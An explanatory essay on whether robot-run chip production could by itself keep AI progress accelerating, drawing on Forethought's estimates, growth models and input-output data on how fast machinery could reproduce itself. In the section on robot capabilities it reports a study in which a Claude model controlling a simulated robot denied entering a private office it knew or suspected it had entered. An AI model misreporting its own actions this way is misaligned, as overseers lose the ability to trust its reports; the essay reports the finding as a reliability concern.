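# Can automated chip production by itself keep AI progress accelerating? Robots, physical capital and scarce natural resources

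## The claim about chip production, and how acceleration is measured

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improvement helps produce the next, and progress becomes very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In the classic version, AI writes better AI software, which then writes better software still. But software runs on chips, which are made in factories called fabs, and fabs depend on mines, power stations and the makers of extremely specialised machines. If AI-controlled robots could do all the work along that chain, more chips would run more AI, which could direct more robots to build more fabs.

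Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that this cycle could keep AI progress accelerating without better algorithms or chip designs at roughly 80%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Their paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, was published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They give lower estimates for software and for chip design.

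### Three feedback loops

The paper distinguishes three ways in which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, making each chip more powerful. In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips without changing their design.

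| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Months, to refit fabs and print new chips | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running fabs | Years, to build new fabs | about 80% | about 5, using energy captured on Earth |

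An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column measures effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers "very rough". They expect the loops to start in the order shown in the table, with chip production last because it involves a huge variety of physical tasks and robotics has progressed slowly.

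Software is already clearly ahead of chip production in automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only in broad outline, and that by August the share was 26%. No fab is close to that level of automation. So if the chip production loop ever runs, the other two loops will probably be running too, and Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from all three together at about 90%. The 80% is for the chip production loop alone.

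Robots mine and transport the raw materials for a fab, then build the fab and operate it to make chips. More chips let developers train more capable models and run more copies of existing ones. The larger AI workforce designs better robots and directs them in building the next fabs.

The loop cannot close without robots, which do the work at every physical link. Algorithms and chips are designed on computers, so better AI can improve that work directly, but it cannot pour concrete until someone has built machines for it to control. The chain of machines is also long. A fab needs lithography tools, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and those tools are made by machines that were themselves made by other machines. Robots that only fitted the last parts into a finished fab would automate less of this chain, with a shorter delay, but they would still have to wait for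 equipment from a human supply chain.

### What counts as acceleration

Davidson and colleagues say AI progress is accelerating when each step in capability, such as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. In recent years, a step of that size has required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, a new step arrives every three years, so progress is rapid but not accelerating. The steps come closer together only if the inputs take less and less time to double.

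Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note to the paper, reduces the question to one number, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative inputs double. "Cumulative" means the running total, so robots built in earlier years count along with this year's. If cumulative inputs grow by g percent, output grows by about r times g percent.

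The note's example starts with 200 units of input that produce 20 units of output in each period. The owners reinvest a tenth of the output, 2 units, and consume the rest, so the inputs grow by 1%. Once the inputs reach 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units of reinvestment, so output must also have doubled for the growth rate to stay the same. The table continues the example through two doublings of inputs. Forethought works out the cases in which each doubling of inputs doubles or quadruples output. The left-hand case, in which output rises by only about 41%, follows from the same arithmetic.

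| Inputs | Output and growth, r = ½ | Output and growth, r = 1 | Output and growth, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20, growing 1% | 20, growing 1% | 20, growing 1% |
| 400 | 28, growing 0.7% | 40, growing 1% | 80, growing 2% |
| 800 | 40, growing 0.5% | 80, growing 1% | 320, growing 4% |

If x is the stock of inputs and k is a constant, the stock grows at the rate dx/dt = kxʳ. Each doubling then takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before it. When r is 1, that factor is 1, and every doubling in the example takes about 69 periods. When r is ½, the first three doublings take about 83, 117 and 166 periods. When r is 2, they take 50, 25 and 12.5 periods, and the times for all the doublings add up to 100 periods, so in the equation the stock becomes infinite at period 100.

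Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines equations of this form and traces the infinity to a hidden assumption that gains feed back into the process instantly. In reality, each trip round a feedback loop takes time. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks towards zero, and does so quickly enough. If the time cannot fall below some minimum, and each trip multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a fast but steady exponential. A loop that includes building fabs very likely has such a minimum. Acceleration in Forethought's sense is still possible under these conditions, because it requires only that doublings get shorter over some stretch, but it would last for a limited time.

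The middle column of the table matters most for what follows. An economy whose output rises in exact proportion to its inputs grows exponentially at a constant rate, so its growth does not accelerate, however high the rate is. Reinvesting more raises the rate only once. If the owners in the example reinvest 20% of output instead of 10%, growth rises from 1% to 2% and stays there. For example, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy with today's methods and no new technology could double its physical output about once a year. After ten years it would be about a thousand times larger, but it would still take about a year to double again. In a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly distinguish machines that can replicate themselves, which would dramatically raise the growth rate, from machines that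 can also improve themselves, which would speed the change up further.

### The human population as an example

Forethought takes its example of r above 1 from history. Twice as many people can farm twice as much land, and they will also have more ideas about how to farm it. If those ideas help, food production more than doubles. The extra food supports more people, so the next doubling of the population comes sooner.

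| Year | World population | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | about 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | about 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | about 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | about 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | about 6.4 billion | – |

On average, each doubling took a bit less than half as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r slightly over 2 by the formula above. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found a close result in data covering a far longer span. As Ord recounts, Kremer's growth rates were roughly proportional to population size, which corresponds to the r = 2 column of the worked example.

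The table should be treated cautiously as evidence about the future, particularly its last rows. An analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, attributes super-exponential growth before about 1880 to a feedback loop in which better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The loop then broke because higher output no longer brought a matching rise in population, and economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Population doubling times kept getting shorter in the twentieth century even though economic growth did not speed up, so they are poor evidence of the mechanism the table is meant to illustrate. The longer record does support the claim that growth has accelerated when output could be turned into more workers and more workers produced better methods. Robots would restore the first condition, since factories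 can make them. It is harder to say whether they would improve methods enough for growth to accelerate.

### The argument for 80%

Forethought argues for the chip production loop on the grounds that twice as many robots can build twice as many things, including robots. The robots and the AI behind them will probably also improve robot technology at least a little, so output more than doubles. Scarce ores and fuels may take more and more work to extract, which would reduce this gain, but Forethought maintains that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. It therefore concludes that r is "robustly above 1".

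Even if the first step of the argument holds perfectly, it gives an r of exactly 1. Any acceleration has to come from the second step, which must add more than the third takes away. Small changes can decide which is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the robots also makes every robot 5% more productive. Output then rises by a factor of 2.1, and r is 1.07. If poorer ores reduce that output by a tenth, the factor falls to 1.89 and r to 0.92, so the economy gradually slows down even though the robots still work as promised.

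The three percentages in Forethought's work also rest on different kinds of evidence. For software, r has been estimated from measured past gains in efficiency, with results including about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 0.8 for chess programs. After several adjustments, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. For chip technology, the history of hardware research suggested an r of about 5 across all inputs, or about 3 for research labour alone. Forethought roughly doubled the second figure, because better chips also make more capable models possible, and then cut it to about 4, because research yields less as the easy gains are used up. For chip production, the loop with the highest percentage, the note gives no measured value. No economy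 has ever run on self-built robots, so the 80% is a judgement about the three-step argument.

Others who accept much of the reasoning have been more cautious. The note says it makes the standard economic case, that the economy shows increasing returns to scale once labour is fully automated, and cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). That review found explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted, and it listed physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions. The difference is partly one of definition, because Erdil and Besiroglu also considered regulation, which Forethought sets aside. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) showed formally that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing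 returns to research. In their simulation this result comes from fully automated software research with slight automation elsewhere, so it lends little support to the claim that chip production would be enough by itself. Davidson and MacAskill have not retreated from their claim, and in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* they discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

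### What the estimate leaves out

The 80% estimate assumes no interference from regulation, cultural resistance, conflict or a deliberate decision to slow AI down. Forethought acknowledges that the chance with everything considered is lower, but doesn't say by how much. The estimate also assumes that extra chips make AI usefully more intelligent. If they don't, both chip loops weaken. Forethought describes the companion note as rough research shared for feedback, and says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions.

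No one at Forethought expects the acceleration to last, either. As a system nears its physical limits, r drops below 1, so the accelerating phase is only the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if machines in space captured all the energy the sun emits. Five orders of magnitude is just under seventeen doublings. If r were 2, the doubling time would halve with each doubling until some other limit intervened. If r were 1.07, as in the invented example, the doubling time would take fourteen doublings to halve once.

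## Why twice as many robots can produce twice as much

Forethought's case for chip production starts from the claim that twice as many robots can build twice as many things. This is an example of the replication argument in economics. If a country built an exact copy of every factory, machine, road and power station it has, and staffed the copies with equally skilled workers, the second set could do whatever the first does, so total output would double. This would require no new inventions. Economists call this constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input exactly doubles output. If output less than doubles, the copy is missing an input.

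Today a country can build a second car plant in a couple of years, but it cannot build the workers to staff it, so labour is the input that doesn't double.

### Growth with a fixed workforce

A standard way to write this is Y = K^0.35 L^0.65, where Y is output, K is physical capital and L is labour. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling only the capital multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27. The extra machines raise output because each worker has more equipment to use, but they add less than the first set did.

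| Capital, as a multiple of today's | Output with a fixed workforce | Output if robots can do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.64 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 11.3 | 1,024 |

With a fixed workforce, r is 0.35. If the owners always reinvest the same share of output, each doubling of the capital takes about 57% longer than the last. Wear slows growth further, because a thousand times as many machines need about a thousand times as many repairs and replacements but produce only eleven times as much. Upkeep eventually absorbs everything the owners reinvest. Binder uses this to explain why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital rather than on more factories, which would have no one to staff them.

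If a robot can do any worker's job, factories can make L. With these exponents, the owners do best if they put 65% of their capital into robots and 35% into everything else. When their capital doubles, they can double both, so output doubles too. The equation then reduces to Y = AK, where K now includes the robots and A is a constant, the output from each unit of capital. This equation leaves out natural resources, such as land and ore, which factories can't make more of.

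This large change requires no new technology beyond the robots and the AI that controls them. Binder points out that economists usually expect growth in the richest countries to depend on new ideas, but that they derive this from models in which nobody can manufacture workers.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that for such an economy to grow by more than 30% a year, an AI system that replaces one worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output the economy invests. They estimate that the computing hardware for one such system costs about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. That estimate doesn't include a robot body. If every AI worker also needed a $30,000 body, a price Binder uses for illustration, the economy would have to invest about 43%. Many jobs need no body, so on these assumptions the required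 share is between 20% and 43%.

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth above 30% a year explosive, but the growth rate in this model is constant. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect the number of robots to grow at a constant rate if robot technology does not improve.

The copying may not need to be perfect for growth to accelerate if part of the output pays for research. Using an estimate of how quickly research in the US economy runs into diminishing returns, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth in such an economy would still accelerate if each doubling of the capital, without any new ideas, multiplied output by only about 1.6. That result depends heavily on the research estimate. Without research, growth would slow down if doubling the capital less than doubled output.

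### Closure

Davidson and Hadshar expect self-replication to involve a set of factories full of different machines that make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group. They think a single robot that builds a copy of itself is unlikely. Many of the machines would look nothing like people. Binder's list includes robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes.

So an industrial system has to double, and it has to contain everything needed to build another one. A humanoid robot needs motors, motors need copper wire, and the wire is made by a machine whose hardened steel dies wear out. If the system can't make new dies, it depends on an outside supplier.

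In the summer of 1980, NASA brought researchers together at the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study automation in space. *Replicating systems concepts*, a chapter in the proceedings (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982), proposes an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself, which could then build more copies. Freitas (1981), who worked on the study, describes a version that would grow from a "seed" of 100 tons.

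Engineers call the requirement closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar machines, defines a factory as having 100% closure if it can make all its own components and all the tools needed to make them. Closure is very tedious to prove. The NASA team explained that a rigorous demonstration would start from a complete inventory of the factory's parts, down to the screws, washers and springs, with the number needed of each. The team argued that closure was plausible but did not compile the inventory.

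It also did not expect the first factories to make everything. It planned to ship in parts that were light but hard to make, such as microelectronic components, ball bearings and precision instruments. Later designers made similar compromises. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes work by the engineer Alex Ellery, whose machines would at first get their electronics, motors and sensors from Earth as "vitamins". Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) would start with equipment that cannot fully reproduce itself and expand it to cover more of its own supply chain. Their model suggests that landing as little as 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years would be enough for full closure.

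Importing a small share of parts is harmless at first but becomes a serious constraint later. If a hypothetical 100-ton factory could make 95% of its own mass, its first copy would need 5 tons of imported parts. After ten doublings, the 1,023 copies would have used more than 5,000 tons of imports, and the next doubling would need more than 5,000 more. The factories can keep doubling only if the supplier of the last 5% doubles its output at the same pace, so in the long run the supplier sets the growth rate.

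The world economy makes all its own machines and imports nothing from elsewhere, so it already has closure in parts. Those parts include chips, which NASA's team thought it easier to import. But the world economy does not have closure without people. For the chip production loop to have it, robots would have to do every task that people now do between the mine and the finished fab.

### Tasks that only people can do

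Economists call their version of the closure problem "weak links" or "bottlenecks". If production needs many different tasks, and more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, the tasks that machines cannot do will increasingly limit what the rest can produce.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the US economy on this idea. Capital or labour can perform each task, and the tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the scarcest task limits output more and more. Better machines raised productivity mainly because businesses kept finding new tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, nearly all the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

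Suppose all tasks are equally important, and machines can do 95% of them in unlimited quantity while people keep doing the other 5% at today's level. The ceiling on output then depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 |

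The range is enormous, and no one knows which row describes an economy that builds robots. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in general, which would put the ceiling between about 7 and 20. The elasticity may be much lower for building a particular machine, since extra steel does not help a factory that is short of bearings.

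In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates, but very slowly. By 2040, output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060, 19% higher. They simulate one future in which machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive. In another, people always keep a small set of tasks, so growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. The two futures look very similar for the first 75 years.

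This counts against the chip production loop less than the small numbers suggest, because they come mostly from the assumed speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to the past and measure past automation by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did in each period. They warn that this is the weakest part of the paper and that the numbers are likely to change. The 80% estimate assumes that robots can already do all the work, and on that assumption Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth. So did an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which required full automation of research as well as of goods. The disagreement is over how long the economy would spend almost fully automated and how much it could grow in the meantime.

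Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because the people whom robots replace in the other 19 tasks can move to the last one. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, five of whom do the task that robots can't. Once robots have taken over everything else, all 100 can do that task, so twenty times as much of it gets done. Since every task can then grow twentyfold, output can too, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The ceilings in the table above are lower because it doesn't count the 95 workers whom robots replace.

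The conclusion follows only if all 95 can do the job. They would have to learn it, be willing to take it, and either live nearby or operate machines remotely. If half of them did, the remaining task could grow about tenfold, and if only a tenth did, about threefold. The reply works well for tasks that most people can learn in weeks, such as guiding a stuck robot, but badly if the last 5% requires rare skills, such as aligning the optics in a lithography tool. Former drivers and shop assistants could not learn those skills before the factories had doubled again.

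AI might shorten the training. Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage before full automation in which AI systems watch workers through cameras and microphones and give them instructions in real time. They guess that this guidance, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. They call the figure uncertain, and the gain would come only once.

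Even if every worker moves, a twentyfold increase is only a little over four doublings, while Forethought expects that chip production could double about seventeen times on Earth. After the first four doublings, growth would slow unless robots had learned the remaining tasks. Binder thinks they probably would have, since an economy twenty times larger could put far more effort into the problem. That seems reasonable for problems of dexterity or reliability, but it is a forecast and not part of the calculation.

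### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots are now improving quickly after years of slow progress. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026). The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most of the tasks tested on real robots remain unsolved.

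In the same month, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

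The results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and most models played a full melody on a toy piano in most of their attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, the task most like factory work. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

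In November, Google DeepMind announced a new model that turns camera images and instructions into movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). It has tested humanoids at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where they picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers 96% of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). The trial is a proof of concept. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long each one took or how fast the line was moving (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

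A person nearby can pick up the occasional bracket that a robot with a 96% success rate drops, but the failures add up when nobody is there. If each step fails independently 4% of the time, the robot will finish a 20-step job without a mistake 44% of the time and a 100-step job about 2% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, so for unattended work the ability to recover may matter more than the success rate on the first attempt.

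Robots also still need human help to learn new tasks, though the amount is falling. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the designer of a set of difficult manual tasks, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, says he badly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. But someone first had to steer the robot through each task hundreds of times. Doing this for every job in a supply chain that runs from mines to fabs would take a lot of human work. Language models need far less practice, but *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on using them to control robots, notes that they pause for a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

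Binder argues that the obstacle has been the lack of a competent controller that costs less than a person, not the machinery itself. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If he is right, progress in AI could quickly lead to progress in robotics, as it seems to have done this autumn. But similar hopes have failed before. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions that general-purpose robots were about ten years away, including a South Korean minister's 2005 forecast that every household in the country would have one by 2020.

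None of these demonstrations comes close to building a factory without people. Robots would have to pour foundations, lift steel, run pipes and high-voltage cables, install and calibrate machines that weigh many tons, and repair one another. The Mercedes robots did one step of one job, in plants that people had built and were running. A site with no people would also depend on the robots' own reports of what they had done, which are not yet reliable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues had Claude models control a simulated robot in situations chosen to expose failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

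## How fast today's machinery could reproduce itself

Once robots can do all the work, an economy can grow only as fast as it can copy its physical capital, meaning the machines, buildings, robots and infrastructure it uses to produce other things. The self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest it can grow if the owners reinvest everything. Statistics offices already collect most of the figures needed to estimate this rate, such as what each industry produces and how much equipment it has.

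### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two quick estimates of how long the first doublings would take with today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it. One compares the value of a factory with the value of the new factories and machines it makes in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion worth a year, its capital can double in a year. If it makes half as much, doubling takes two years.

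For US manufacturing as a whole, Davidson and Hadshar used value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys from other industries. In 2022, manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the capital would take about two years to double. They mistakenly print both figures in billions instead of trillions. The table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* in the Economic Report of the President (2025) lists manufacturing's value added that year as $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reposts official data, lists $2,810 billion of fixed assets for makers of nondurable goods alone.

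Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They consider construction time a small factor, although complex factories often take more than a year to build and building them faster may cost more. The ratio also ignores labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would probably cost less than people and could keep factories running day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to outweigh the labour cost. Finally, they guess that very capable AI managers and workers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. These adjustments bring the doubling time to about a year or less, but without the productivity guess it would stay near two years.

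Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Doubling the number of robots in five months is too fast, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of a factory, which its owners pay off over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the owners would have to pay for the new factories within that year, so this part of a robot's cost would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar judge that both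 problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years. This roughly fits the figures. A robot would earn about $480,000 in two years, and even if its whole $100,000 cost were factory costs, paying them off in two years instead of ten would raise it only to $500,000. They settle on one to two years, then halve it on the assumption that half the present cost of a robot is for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

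In the main text they conclude that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with a looser "few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, but their production could draw on suppliers and workers from the rest of the economy.

Neither estimate covers the whole supply chain. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and buildings from industries that need very different amounts of capital. Dividing CEIC's figures for fixed assets by the value added in the Economic Report of the President shows that fixed assets equaled about five months of value added for construction in 2023 and about five years for mining. How fast the economy could copy itself therefore depends on how much construction, mining and other output that would require.

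### Von Neumann's model and a two-industry example

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this speed in a paper published in English in 1945. In his model, industries turn goods into more goods, and production needs nothing in fixed supply. The economy can expand even its workforce by producing what workers consume. For any mix of industries, the good whose supply grows most slowly eventually limits the growth of the rest. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate this slowest good can reach under any mix. All goods then grow at the same rate, which economists call balanced growth.

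An invented economy that makes only machines and steel shows how the calculation works.

| | To make one machine | To make one unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.2 | 0 |
| Machines worn out | 0 | 0.1 |
| Machines tied up to produce one unit a year | 1 | 0.5 |

For simplicity, machines wear out only in the steel mills. Let m be the number of machines made in a year, s the units of steel, and λ the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, so s = 0.2m. Some of the new machines replace worn-out ones and the rest expand the stock, so

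m = 0.1s + λ(m + 0.5s).

The bracketed term is the stock of machines in both industries. To grow at the rate λ, the economy must add λ times that stock each year. Replacing s with 0.2m gives m = 0.02m + 1.1λm, so λ = 0.98/1.1, or about 0.89 per year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693/λ, or about nine months.

The mix of industries matters as much as the machines themselves. Suppose the economy has 110 machines and can put them to either use.

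| Machines in steel mills | Machines in machine shops | Machines built per year | Growth rate of the stock, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 | 0.67 |

If five machines are in the mills, half the machine shops sit idle for lack of steel, but if 30 are, most of the mills make steel that nobody can use.

For many industries, the two equations become one:

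x = Ax + λBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. A contains what each industry uses up per unit of output, including the equipment that wears out, and B contains the equipment and buildings it ties up. In the example, the first two rows of the table make up A and the last row makes up B. The equation requires the economy to produce exactly enough of every good to cover what it uses up and what it needs to grow, with nothing left for consumption. The Perron–Frobenius theorem gives a single highest λ and the mix of industries that sustains it.

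### The calculation for the United States

Binder solves this equation with official data in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Most of A comes from an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, Binder writes, came within a couple of percentage points. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the table from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. This takes so long that the newest detailed table covers 2017.

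Binder uses the 398 industries for which the table tracks both the industry and its main product. He divides each purchase by the buyer's total output, which gives, for example, the dollars of steel used per dollar of cars. To fill in B, he takes the value of each industry's equipment and structures per dollar of yearly output, splits it into about 60 types of asset, and assigns each type to the industry that makes it. Trucks, for example, are assigned to vehicle makers and warehouses to construction. He also adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, since private industry couldn't run without them. This raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

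Binder next accounts for wear by adding the capital that each industry must replace to the materials it uses up. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures lose 2–4%, so an electronics factory must replace its capital much faster than a power company.

If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the growth rate λ would be 0.61 per year. The economy would grow by 84% in a year and double in a little over thirteen months.

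Robots and computers are not free, so Binder adds an industry for each. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it runs almost continuously. Its parts come from the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical industries. The AI runs on data-centre servers with eight chips each. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. That is roughly $3,300 of computing hardware per worker, well below the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed.

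The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How intensively plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing priced in | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (0.9) | 0.72 (1.0) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency, day and night as in wartime | 0.85 (0.8) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.46 (1.5) |
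| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 (0.5) | 1.26 (0.6) | 0.69 (1.0) |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows. Robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. Running plants for longer reduces the capital needed for each ton of steel but not the ore or electricity. The figures assume machines age at the same rate however hard they work. If machines wore out in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the rate with no stops about 0.09 lower.

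### What the fastest-growing economy would make

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at the fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Binder's rates apply only after the US economy has shifted toward making machinery, which would have to reach sixteen times its present share of output. Binder expects that shift to take several years, with electricity taking about four years to double for the first time.

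How quickly a robot pays for itself has little effect on how fast the economy can grow, because robots and data centres together make up about 2% of output. At $30 an hour, Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy needs more than a year to double at present working hours. The robot's earnings can't produce a larger economy until the steel mills, power stations and machine shops have grown too.

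In Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate at present working hours from 0.56 to 0.33 and raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder concludes that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, but the economy would take almost twice as long to double. Growth would still be far faster than anything in history.

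The two-industry example shows why. Suppose the machine shops also need robots worth 0.05 of a machine for each machine they make per year. The growth rate then falls from 0.89 to 0.98/1.15, or 0.85. If the robots cost ten times as much, they become a large part of the capital, and the growth rate falls to 0.98/1.6, or 0.61.

A tenfold error is easiest to imagine in the estimate for computing. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion calculations per second is plausibly enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. In Binder's results, the cost of robots and computing adds about a tenth of a year to the doubling time, and ten times that cost adds about a year. By simple extrapolation, a hundred times the cost would add about ten years. Computing is only part of that cost, but a hundredfold increase in computing costs alone would probably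 still add several years. Binder replies that the cost of any given level of AI capability is falling rapidly, so such a delay might not last. But the growth rate would then depend on better technology, which his calculation is meant to leave out.

### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that inflate output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look unreliable. The rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. At those rates, their economies would double in 1.0 to 1.8 years.

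The figure for the United States is 0.54 in this comparison, against 0.61 with the detailed table. Binder attributes the gap to the coarser tables, which average together industries that need very different amounts of capital. The comparison makes it unlikely that the result is due to a peculiarity of US statistics. It can't show whether the method is sound, since any flaw in it would affect every country. It also leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

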